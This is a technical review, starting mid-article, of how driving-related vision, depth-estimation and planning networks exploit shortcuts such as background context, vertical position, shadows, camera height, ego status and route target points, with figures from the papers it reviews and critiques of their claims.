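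The table gives mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5, a score out of 100 averaged over the classes. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 are standard convolutional networks that extract image features for the detectors.

| Detector | Original streets | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-50 with mask pooling | 73.6 | 59.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.9 | 9.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with mask pooling | 54.7 | 43.8 |
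| ALDI++ | 70.1 | 50.7 |

All five detectors did worse on random backgrounds. Some of the loss probably comes from the editing, since a pasted car may have the wrong lighting and no ground beneath it. But the ordinary ResNet-50 detector lost 22 points, while the version with mask pooling lost 14 on the same edited pictures.

Mask pooling is not yet a practical remedy, because it needs the true outline of every road user at test time as well as in training. These outlines give the detector the objects' locations, which are part of what it is supposed to detect. The method is also sensitive to errors in the outlines. When Son and colleagues enlarged them by a factor of 1.1, the score on the original streets fell from 73.6 to 65.6, about the same as without mask pooling. At a factor of 1.2, it fell to 53.8. A vehicle would have to get the outlines from a segmentation network, which may itself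 depend on context.

### Pieces of street that count as cars

Both of these experiments removed context, whereas Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, in *Patch Shortcuts*, added small pieces of it to pictures without cars. Using pictures from A2D2, a dataset of 41,277 traffic images from the carmaker Audi, they trained a ResNet-50 classifier, which drew no boxes, to detect whether a picture contained a car. They labelled pictures "car" if cars covered at least 2% of the pixels and "no car" if cars covered 0.3% or less, and discarded the rest. The network was right 97.5% of the time.

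To find suspicious patches, Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a second network, a BagNet, on the same task. A BagNet scores small patches of a picture separately, here 17 by 17 pixels, and averages the scores, so its output shows how much each patch counted towards "car". They picked out patches that were among the top 1% of evidence for a car but contained no car according to the human-drawn labels. Many showed vegetation, buildings, trash cans or kerbs, and most came from the sides of the road.

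They then copied each patch to 198 positions in its own picture, one at a time, and ran the ResNet-50 on each resulting picture. Its rate of false "car" answers rose from 10% to 20%. On average, a suspicious patch produced a false answer at 20.6 of the 198 positions.

Pasting any patch creates artificial edges, so the researchers ran controls. Patches chosen at random from car-free areas worked at 11.9 positions on average. Suspicious patches worked at only 5 to 8 positions when the researchers scrambled their pixels or replaced each patch with its average colour. The pattern in the patch therefore mattered, but a random patch still had more than half the effect of a suspicious one.

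Patches worked best in the lower part of the picture, particularly on the left, where oncoming cars usually are, and had almost no effect above street level. The ResNet-50 had evidently learned where cars appear as well as what they look like. Deciding whether a small picture of 100 by 160 pixels contains a car is much easier than locating every car in it, so the 20% is only weak evidence of how often a driving detector would report a car that isn't there.

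### Colour and background in newer detectors

An unintended feature can also lie inside an object's bounding box. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) noticed that detectors for driving often mistook white objects for trucks. They built four training sets from cropped pictures of buses and trucks, in which the probability that a truck was white ranged from 0.75 to 0.9. As that probability rose, accuracy for trucks on test sets with the same bias rose by 4.2%, but mean average precision for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

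Judged only by the biased tests, the detector would have seemed to be improving. Neither a context score nor a change of background would have revealed the problem, because colour belongs to the truck rather than its surroundings. The test covered only two classes in simplified pictures, and Li and colleagues say the full extent of such reliance is hard to quantify.

Their remedy, Cauvis, adds trainable components to DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, to suppress features such as colour. They report gains of 15.9% to 31.4% over earlier methods in weather or lighting absent from the detector's training data. However, putting DINOv2 without Cauvis into Faster R-CNN, an older detector, raised the score in daytime fog from 33.5 to 50.6. Suppressing the reliance on colour therefore cannot explain all of the gains over earlier methods.

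*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested whether five detectors of different designs, including the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR, still depended on backgrounds. The researchers took COCO photographs with a single object and replaced everything around it with a real scene that contained no detectable objects. Missed objects increased by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while the total number of boxes fell by 31% to 44%. These percentages are relative to each detector's original performance, so a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a 227% increase.

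That largest increase was for Faster R-CNN, yet its average precision, summarized across the new backgrounds, was still 89% of the original level. It also made 42% fewer false detections, which may have offset some of the misses. Missed objects and false detections have different consequences for a vehicle, so average precision alone would misrepresent the risk.

For most of the missed objects, the detector produced no well-placed box at any confidence. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that a detector produced a candidate box with an IoU of at least 0.5, however low its confidence, 22.5% less often on the least suitable backgrounds than in the original pictures. When both versions had such a box, its confidence was only 3.3% lower on average on the new background. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the lost objects. The drop in an existing box's score, which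 Dreyer and colleagues measured for frisbees, can also understate the effect of context, because a detector may produce no box at all.

To rank the backgrounds by suitability, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often an object o and a type of scene p occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) ÷ (P(o) × P(p))] ÷ −log₂ P(o, p)

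The co-occurrence score is 0 if the object and scene are independent, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do. Pizza and a pizzeria score 0.87, while pizza and a Zen garden score −0.18. Detection was best for pairs that scored near 0 and got worse towards both ends of the scale.

The same pattern appeared in 36,335 objects from unedited COCO photographs, so pasting cannot be the whole cause. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the fifth with the least suitable scenes than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the fifth with the most suitable scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that in very familiar scenes a detector relies on the object having a particular size, lighting or arrangement, and fails when the object does not match. This explanation fits pasted objects better than unedited ones. Familiar scenes may also be more crowded or show the object smaller,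 which would make detection harder for reasons unrelated to context.

The researchers retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 extra images in which they had changed an object's background, size, angle or position. On unedited test photographs, the retrained versions missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects than a version trained without the extra images, and average precision rose by 1.1% to 2.6%. The retrained versions also drew 22% to 36% more boxes, some of which may be false detections. COCO is not a driving dataset, and nobody has yet shown that this training would help a vehicle find a car on an unfamiliar road.

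## Distance estimates based on an object's vertical position in the image

A detector's box shows where an object is in the image, but a vehicle also needs the object's distance. Some networks estimate this from a single camera image by assigning a distance to every pixel, a task called monocular depth estimation. A single image is ambiguous because a small object nearby and a large one far away can cover the same pixels. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), current networks resolve this ambiguity by using large numbers of images to learn visual cues to distance. A cue may be reliable in those images only because the same camera on the same car took all of them.

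### Distance from size and distance from position

An object's apparent size gives its distance through the formula

Z = f × H ÷ h

Z is the distance from the camera, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's true height and h is its height in the image, also in pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall that covers 54 pixels is 720 × 1.5 ÷ 54 = 20 metres away.

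The object's vertical position gives the same distance in another way:

Z = f × Y ÷ y

Here Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the object's ground contact point, where it touches the road. If the camera is level, the horizon runs through the middle of the image. The farther away an object is, the closer its ground contact point is to the horizon. If the camera is 1.65 metres up and a car's wheels meet the road 60 pixels below the horizon, the car is 720 × 1.65 ÷ 60 = 19.8 metres away.

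The size formula requires the object's true height, so it works only for objects the network can recognise. The position formula works for anything standing on the road, but it requires flat ground and a known camera height and angle.

People also judge distance from other cues, such as overlapping objects, converging parallel lines, shading, and the finer texture of distant surfaces. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) expected only size and vertical position to matter much in KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes from Karlsruhe. For example, the images are too coarse for texture or focus blur to help, and bluish haze is a useful cue only over kilometres.

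### Cars pasted at the wrong size or height

Van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a convolutional network trained to estimate depth on image pairs from two side-by-side cameras. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into other KITTI images in places where a vehicle could plausibly be, such as an empty neighbouring lane. They did not know the cars' true distances, so they used relative distances, starting at 1 for a car at its original size and position and increasing in steps of 0.1 up to 3.

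In the control pictures, the car both shrank and moved towards the horizon, as a real car would appear to do when farther away. At a relative distance of 3, a car whose wheels started 90 pixels below the horizon would be a third as tall, with its wheels 30 pixels below the horizon. In a second set, the car moved but kept its size, and in a third, it shrank but its wheels stayed in place.

MonoDepth's estimates for the control pictures were close to the correct values, so pasting alone did not disrupt them. When only the position changed, the estimates still tracked the distance, although they were slightly too high and varied more. The estimates did not change when only the size did, even for a car shrunk to a third of its original size.

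The abstract's conclusion that the network "ignores" apparent size is a little too strong. If size had no influence, the estimates for cars that were moved but not resized should have matched the control. Instead, the estimated distances were too large. A compromise between position and size would have made them too small, because the cars were too large for their position. One possible reason for the error is that van Dijk and de Croon took the distance estimate from the area around the car's lights. On a car that has not shrunk, the lights are higher in the image, where the scene is generally farther away.

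### What happens when the camera tilts

A camera on a car tilts slightly whenever the suspension moves. This shifts the whole image up or down, including the points where objects touch the ground. A network can correct for the shift by locating the horizon in each image, but it will misjudge distances if it treats the horizon as fixed.

MonoDepth only partly accounted for camera tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon first used the tilt already present in unedited KITTI images, where the horizon moved by about 10 pixels either way. They found the true horizon with a laser scanner and the network's implied horizon by extending the road in its depth map to infinite distance. On average, the implied horizon moved 0.60 pixels for each pixel the true one moved. Errors in the laser-based horizon would also lower this slope, so they ran a second test with exactly known shifts. They cropped each image at seven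 heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, to imitate a tilt of 2 to 3 degrees. The slope was 0.71, and the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.92.

In a hypothetical example, the camera described earlier tilts upwards by 0.8 degrees, which moves the picture down by 10 pixels. The wheels of the car at 19.8 metres are now 70 pixels below the middle of the image. If the network corrects for 7.1 of the 10 pixels, it places the wheels 62.9 pixels below the horizon and estimates the car's distance as 1,188 ÷ 62.9 = 18.9 metres.

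| Share of the 10-pixel shift corrected | Estimate for a car at 19.8 m | Estimate for a car at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.8 m | 60.0 m |
| 71% | 18.9 m | 52.3 m |
| 60% | 18.6 m | 49.9 m |
| 0% | 17.0 m | 39.9 m |

The error grows quickly with distance because a faraway car's wheels are only a few pixels below the horizon. Its sign depends on the direction of the tilt. When the car carrying the camera brakes, its nose dips and the picture moves up, so the same partial correction would give an estimate of about 70 metres for the car at 60 metres.

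Van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that tilting affected MonoDepth's estimated distances to obstacles as well as its estimated horizon. They also simulated a sideways roll by cropping rotated rectangles from the images. MonoDepth detected the roll but again underestimated it.

Another experiment suggests where a network might get its partial correction. In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019) trained a second network to hide as much of each picture as possible while keeping a depth network's output nearly the same. For networks trained on KITTI, the visible part always included the area around the vanishing point, where the edges of the road appear to meet. On a flat road this point is on the horizon, so the area would help a network find the camera's tilt, but the experiment does not show that the networks used it that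 way.

### The fridge, the dog and the shadow

When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, MonoDepth did not reliably detect them, although a network that relies on ground contact points should be able to place any object on the road, familiar or not. MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road where the objects stood.

Removing all colour from KITTI pictures raised the average error only slightly, from 12.4% of the true distance to 13.0%, and giving objects false colours raised it to 12.8%. Replacing each kind of object with a flat patch of its average colour raised the error much more, to 24.4%. With unrealistic flat colours, the error was 19.2%, which suggests that contrast between neighbouring areas mattered more than realistic colour.

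MonoDepth also detected objects with unfamiliar shapes. It recognized a pasted triangle with a car's texture and another in plain black, and seemed to estimate their distances from their lowest points. Van Dijk and de Croon then erased parts of a car. When only its bottom and side edges were left, the network still filled in an almost complete car. Without the bottom edge, it produced two thin, separate objects.

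Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it that forms a sharp edge against the road. This edge marks where the car meets the ground, and therefore its distance, so responding to it lowers a network's training loss. MonoDepth could do well on KITTI without learning to find obstacles that lack such an edge. When van Dijk and de Croon painted a similar shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, although it cut the fridge off at the gap between its two doors.

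These examples are single pictures, without a count of successes and failures. A pasted fridge with no shadow is also unnatural, since a real one would usually darken the road beneath it. The risk is greater for objects whose lower edge blends into the road, because the network may leave them out of the depth map altogether.

### Whether reliance on vertical position is a defect

The link between vertical position and distance follows from geometry, unlike the link between a copyright tag and a horse. People also use vertical position to judge distance. Van Dijk and de Croon describe an experiment in which prism glasses shifted people's view, and their distance judgements depended on an object's angle below their expected eye level. But people use this cue more flexibly. They judge lower objects to be farther away when the background looks like a ceiling, and an object's apparent size also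 influences their judgements.

*GenDepth* (2023), a paper on depth networks for ground vehicles, calls ignoring the vertical-position cue "both impossible and undesirable". A network that relied mainly on object size would do badly on images with no recognisable object, and the black triangle supports this argument. A better criticism of MonoDepth is that it partly treated one car's camera position as a constant, a shortcut that fails when that position changes.

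Later work showed that changing the camera's height can cause large errors in 3D detectors, which estimate an object's position and dimensions in metres. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested GUP Net, a detector trained in a driving simulator with the camera at car height. When they raised the camera by 0.76 metres, as on a truck, its average precision fell from 53.8 to 7.2, counting only boxes with a 3D IoU of at least 0.7, and it placed objects an average of 0.63 metres too near. With the camera 0.70 metres below car height, average precision was 9.5 and the detector placed objects an average of 0.53 metres too far away. Supplying the true distances raised average precision with the higher camera to 39.0, so distance was the largest source of error but not the only one.

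For a network that assumes the old camera height, the position formula predicts errors in this direction but of a different size. If the original height were 1.65 metres, such a network would underestimate every distance by about 32%, or more than 6 metres for a car at 20 metres. GUP Net must therefore have used other evidence as well.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy averages the detector's usual estimate with one calculated from the position formula and the new camera height. They report an improvement of more than 45% at unfamiliar heights, which they attribute to opposite errors cancelling. When the camera was higher, the formula overestimated distance and the detector underestimated it. Their proof that the errors must be opposite is doubtful. Raising the camera increases Y but also moves the contact point down, and for a correctly located point the two changes cancel exactly. The proof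 omits the second change as negligible. The opposite errors they measured therefore probably come from mistakes in locating the contact point, and may not recur in other detectors.

*DAPM* (2026), designed for drones, instead gives the network a map of how far away flat ground would be at each pixel, along with the image. It computes this map from the camera's height, pitch, roll and field of view. The network can depart from the map, which is necessary because real ground is uneven and measurements of the camera's angle contain errors.

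### Which cues newer networks encode

Van Dijk and de Croon studied one network trained on one dataset, and said they did not know whether others behaved the same way. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) asked a different question about 20 large pretrained networks, namely whether each network's internal features contained the information that six human depth cues require: elevation (vertical position relative to the horizon), size, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective and texture.

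For each cue, Danier and colleagues froze the network and trained a small additional network, called a probe, to solve a task using the frozen network's features. The elevation task was to locate the horizon, which may be hidden behind buildings or hills. The size task was to decide which of two objects was larger in reality, and the light and shadow task was to decide whether a given shadow belonged to a given object. Guessing would score about 50% on the size and shadow tasks. When the researchers did the six tasks themselves, they averaged 95%.

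The table gives the probes' scores for four of the networks. The last column is the share of pixels in indoor photographs whose depth a simple probe estimated to within a factor of 1.25.

| Network | Horizon | Size | Shadow | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 27.6% | 68.4% | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| MiDaS, an older depth network | 71.0% | 77.7% | 77.7% | 73.9% |
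| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 79.1% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| Depth Anything V2, a newer depth network | 83.7% | 83.5% | 84.7% | 94.1% |

Networks that scored well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well. DINOv2, which had no depth training, outperformed MiDaS on all three cues in the table. Danier and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on the six tasks. Its depth score fell slightly, to 87.1%, but rose to 88.5% when they combined the new features with the original ones.

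Newer networks thus contain much of the information needed to correct for a tilted camera and to judge distance from size, but a probe cannot establish that they use it. The probe is itself trained on the task, so it may extract information that has little effect on the network's depth estimates. The pasted cars were informative because their size and position disagreed, and DepthCues has no such pictures.

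Direct tests show that camera changes still affect depth networks. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, altered one aspect at a time of computer-generated scenes and ran nine depth networks on them, including Depth Anything V2. On their measure of how much a network's error varied, rolling the camera averaged 0.42 and changing the lighting 0.18. However, they rescaled each depth map to fit the object before measuring the error, so the scores reflect how well the networks recovered the object's shape. A network could place the whole object at the wrong distance without penalty.

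### Conflicting cues in vision-language models

The recent experiments most similar to the pasted-car experiment test vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in text. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven of these models which of two objects was closer. In computer-generated scenes, the researchers could make the closer object smaller or place it higher in the picture without changing which object was closer.

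Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time when object size and vertical position both agreed with the true order, 50.2% when size was misleading, and 42.8% when vertical position was misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 7.4% with misleading positions, so it nearly always chose the lower object. Misleading positions reduced accuracy more than misleading sizes in eight of the eleven models. The effect was smaller in real photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 75.0%.

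The preference for position may arise because position predicts distance better than apparent size does in ordinary photographs. The lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs at clearly different heights in the picture, while the larger object was closer in only 58.1% of pairs with clearly different apparent sizes. Zou and Marttinen caution that this does not establish the cause of the preference.

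The experiment also shows that a probe's success is weak evidence about a model's answers. On the scenes with misleading positions, a probe of Qwen3-VL-8B's internal features gave the correct order 99.0% of the time, but the model itself answered correctly only 42.8% of the time. Instructing the model to avoid the two cues lowered its accuracy to 36.0%. Strengthening the internal depth signal raised its accuracy to 71.4%, so the signal could influence the answer but had normally been too weak to override the object's position. This intervention is not a general fix, since it made Gemma-4-31B less accurate on real photographs.

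Standard tests can hide the problem because they contain few questions in which the farther object is lower in the image. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that the farther object was higher in 80.9% of the depth questions in one benchmark and clearly lower in only 10.7%. They built a simulated tunnel in which objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling, so height in the image no longer indicates distance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. For the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the figures were 0.95 and 0.88.

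Larger models and more training data therefore seem to help, but not reliably. Two million extra training examples on spatial questions shrank one model's gap on a set of real photographs from 34 percentage points to 3. On another set, the same amount of extra training widened Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gap from 22 points to 37. All of these questions are only about which object is closer, so the results don't measure how many metres of error a misleading position would cause in a vehicle's distance estimates.

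## Driving networks that predict actions from the car's own past motion

A vehicle that has located the road and the objects on it must still decide how to steer, accelerate and brake. Some driving networks learn to do this by reproducing the actions of a human driver, which is called imitation learning. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs an observation, such as a camera image, with the driver's action at that moment. The network is trained like a classifier, with the action as the label.

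In recordings of human driving, the car's recent motion strongly predicts the driver's next action, because drivers rarely change what they are doing from one instant to the next. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second, and in one minute the driver switches four times between accelerator and brake. A rule that repeats the last action is right in 596 of the 600 frames, or 99.3%. It is wrong only in the four frames where the driver responded to something. If the rule controlled the car, it would keep repeating its own last action, so a car that was accelerating would never brake.

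A driver's last action predicts the next one mainly because both have the same cause, such as a traffic light that stays red. Researchers call it causal confusion when a network relies on something that accompanies the driver's actions rather than on what causes them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls it the copycat problem when that something is the previous action.

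### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with two imagined networks that learn from the same drives. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. The first network can predict braking from the light, so its training error is low, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. The second has to predict braking from what is ahead, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well despite having less information.

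The brake light was a thought experiment, and the measurements came from simpler tasks. These were two simulated control problems, MountainCar and a one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the network's input included the previous action, which the researchers drew as a number on the screen in the games. In the other version, they replaced the previous action with random noise in the control problems and left the images unchanged in the games. Both versions used the same network design and demonstrations.

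All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When put in control, the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, these networks predicted the held-back actions better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset. The network then attempts the task with different subsets, and a linear regression estimates from its scores which inputs to keep. The regression gives each input its own weight because testing every subset would be impractical; the 30 numbers that described a Pong frame have about a billion subsets. On MountainCar and Hopper, after tens of attempts, the network performed nearly as well as one that had never been given the previous action.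 But a car cannot safely make such attempts in traffic, because some subsets could hide pedestrians from the network. A variant in which an expert supplied the correct action in selected situations did not work on the Atari games.

A network can also learn to copy past actions from a measurement that is not itself an action. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a driving controller that received the car's acceleration, which largely reveals the previous command. Each upward gear change briefly interrupted the torque, and the controller then copied the low acceleration, so the car kept accelerating weakly. The researchers removed acceleration from the motion input and kept only forward speed and the rate of turning. They also calculated the rate of turning from past measurements alone, because including the next measurement would have given the controller information about what the expert did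 next.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, researchers run a network on recorded sensor data and compare its output with what the human driver did. The output does not affect the next frame, which also comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the network's action moves the car and so changes the next camera images. A network that copies the previous action looks good in an open-loop test because it is copying the human driver's action, whereas in a closed-loop test it copies its own.

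De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving a network the car's past positions lowered its prediction error on held-back recordings from 0.989 to 0.834, but the network drove worse. It averaged 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the network without past positions, and 6.5 ± 5.7 collisions, compared with 3.4 ± 2.6. The collision counts varied widely, so they would be weak evidence alone, but the network with past positions also did worse on the distance measure.

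Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, write that causal confusion typically shows up as low open-loop error but poor closed-loop performance. They look for misleading inputs by varying the state in which a task begins. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that causes the expert's actions, but they tested it only on two simple control tasks.

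### Cars that stop and do not start again

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, tested causal confusion in a closed loop in the driving simulator CARLA. The expert was a program with access to the exact positions of everything in the simulation, and the researchers kept 100 hours of its driving. Their network received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and produced the controls. To pass a test drive, the car had to reach its goal within a time limit and without a collision. The researchers ran 25 drives at each of three traffic levels, and the tests included a town and two kinds of weather absent from training.

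The car often stopped and never started again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. At ten frames a second, a 30-second wait at a red light adds about 300 training frames of a stationary car with the throttle off, but only one in which it starts to move. The network therefore learns that zero speed predicts staying still, so once the car has stopped for any reason, it tends to stay stopped. Withholding the speed would not solve this, because the network needs it to judge whether to accelerate or brake.

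The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of training data. Codevilla and colleagues counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. In the new town with new weather and no traffic, a network trained on 10 hours of driving succeeded in 91% of drives and ran out of time in 4%, while one trained on 100 hours succeeded in 55% and ran out of time in 42%. Inertia may explain only part of the 42%, because a car can also run out of time when it is lost or slow. But in the new town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8%.

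The remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the image, so that its image features would include visual cues to speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. In the empty new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%. In regular traffic there, the rate rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still stopped and never restarted.

### Planning without camera images

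Many driving systems in research are end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data into a planned path through stages that are all trained together. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how much such planners use their cameras by running open-loop tests on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The usual score is the distance in metres between the car's planned and recorded positions, here averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead.

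Li and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, without camera input. It received only a driving command and the car's ego status, meaning its speed, acceleration and yaw angle. The table compares it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The last column is based on whether planned paths hit the edge of the road, a measure that Li and colleagues added.

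| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Road-edge collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
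| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP had the lowest average error in the table. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually enough. Another is that an error in metres does not distinguish a harmless deviation from one that takes the car off the road. Ego-MLP hit the road edge nearly twice as often as UniAD with both inputs.

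Li and colleagues altered VAD's inputs one at a time. Blank images reduced its object detection score to zero but raised the planning error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, whereas halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. The blank images are the stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the planner had no visual information about the road or other vehicles, yet its error on the standard measure barely rose. The false speed is weaker evidence because it would mislead even a planner that made full use of its cameras. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds, but only 15 at half that speed.

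The new measure also has a weakness. When the researchers set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stand almost still and therefore rarely hit the road edge. Optimising for one measure can also worsen another. UniAD normally adjusts its planned path to avoid other road users, which lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%.

Visual information about the road did help in turns. Li and colleagues built a camera-based planner without ego status, then trained a second version to also recognise map features such as lanes. The second version had a lower collision rate in turns (0.78% versus 2.25%) but a higher one on straight stretches (0.91% versus 0.40%). Because turns made up only about 13% of the test scenes, its average collision rate was higher, and choosing by that average would have meant rejecting the version that was better in turns.

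### Steering towards the next point on the route

The route information given to a planner can also provide a shortcut. In CARLA, planners commonly receive target points, which are positions in the middle of the lane that mark the route about every 30 metres. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained the planner TransFuser with target points and, separately, with plain commands such as "turn right". They tested both versions in two towns not used in training and averaged the results over three training runs. With target points, TransFuser completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them. With commands, it completed 56% and strayed far from them 0.86 times per kilometre.

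A car trained by imitation usually drifts, because each small steering error takes it to positions that the expert never occupied. Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane to see how target points prevented this. The planned path then led towards the nearest target point. The expert had always driven through these points, so steering towards them lowers the training error, and it also returns the car to the middle of its lane.

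This shortcut is useful as long as the next target point is close. If the point lies beyond a bend, a straight line to it cuts the corner, and Jaeger and colleagues show TransFuser and another planner, TCP, heading into the opposing lane. TransFuser also draws a map of the surrounding road, which was quite accurate in this scene, but the planner did not use that information. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the cause is a step that averages the network's features over the whole scene, which discards their positions and leaves the target point as the easiest guide to direction.

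They replaced this step with a transformer decoder that keeps the positions. Route completion rose to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras, from which the network can learn to return from a wrong position, reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. The cars in these tests drove at less than 35 km/h, and CARLA's target points are accurate. On a real road, an outdated map or a positioning error could put a target point in the wrong place, and a planner with this shortcut might steer towards it.

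### Removing the influence of context

Each remedy so far deals with one known cue. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead try to remove misleading associations throughout a planner. In their causal diagram, S is the network's representation of the scene, Y is its output, and Z is the wider context, such as the type of location. An arrow from S to Y represents the effect the network should learn. Arrows also lead from Z to both S and Y, making Z a confounder, so S and Y can be associated through Z even where S does not affect Y.

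Tang and colleagues identify this pattern at several stages of VAD. In perception, they call it co-occurrence bias: pedestrians and strollers often appear together, so VAD may treat a stroller as evidence of a pedestrian, as YOLOv6 treated a dog as evidence of a frisbee. In planning, other cars may brake mostly at intersections, so the planner may learn to slow down there. It could then brake at an empty intersection, or respond too slowly to a braking car elsewhere.

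Their method draws on a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ P(Y | S = s, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The "do" means setting S to s rather than observing it, and the sum runs over all contexts z. Suppose intersections make up 20% of all scenes but 80% of scenes with a braking car ahead. When the car ahead brakes, the driver slows down 90% of the time at intersections and 60% of the time elsewhere. In the recordings, the driver therefore slows down in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of the scenes with a braking car. The adjustment weights each context by how common it is overall, which gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. The 18-point difference arises because braking cars are more common at intersections in the data.

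Recordings do not come with a label for every relevant context, so CausalVAD uses patterns found by clustering instead. Tang and colleagues ran a trained VAD over the training data and collected its internal descriptions of objects, map features and the movements of other road users. They grouped these into 10 typical patterns for objects, 3 for map features and 6 for movements. They then trained a new network with two added modules. One uses the patterns to correct the class scores for objects and map features. The other estimates the part of each description that the patterns could predict and subtracts some of it before later stages use the description.

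The table compares CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD on which it builds.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, nuScenes | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Collisions, nuScenes | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Average error in turns | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Average error with speed input set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Success rate, closed-loop simulator Bench2Drive | 14.2% | 19.4% |

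Tang and colleagues claim the lowest average error of all the methods they compare, but their results list another planner, ORION, at 0.34 metres. They also present the speed test as evidence that CausalVAD depends less on ego status. Its error grew by fewer metres than VAD-tiny's, but both errors became about nine times as large. The closed-loop result is more informative than the nuScenes error, because Ego-MLP scored well on nuScenes without cameras. In the closed-loop test, CausalVAD improved on its starting point but succeeded on only about one in five routes, compared with 48.6% for the planner DriveMoE.

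It is also uncertain whether the improvement comes from removing confounders. The 19 patterns are clusters in VAD's own features, and some may describe things that should affect driving, such as intersections, which are often a good reason to slow down. The added modules might instead help by making the network less sensitive to details of the training data.

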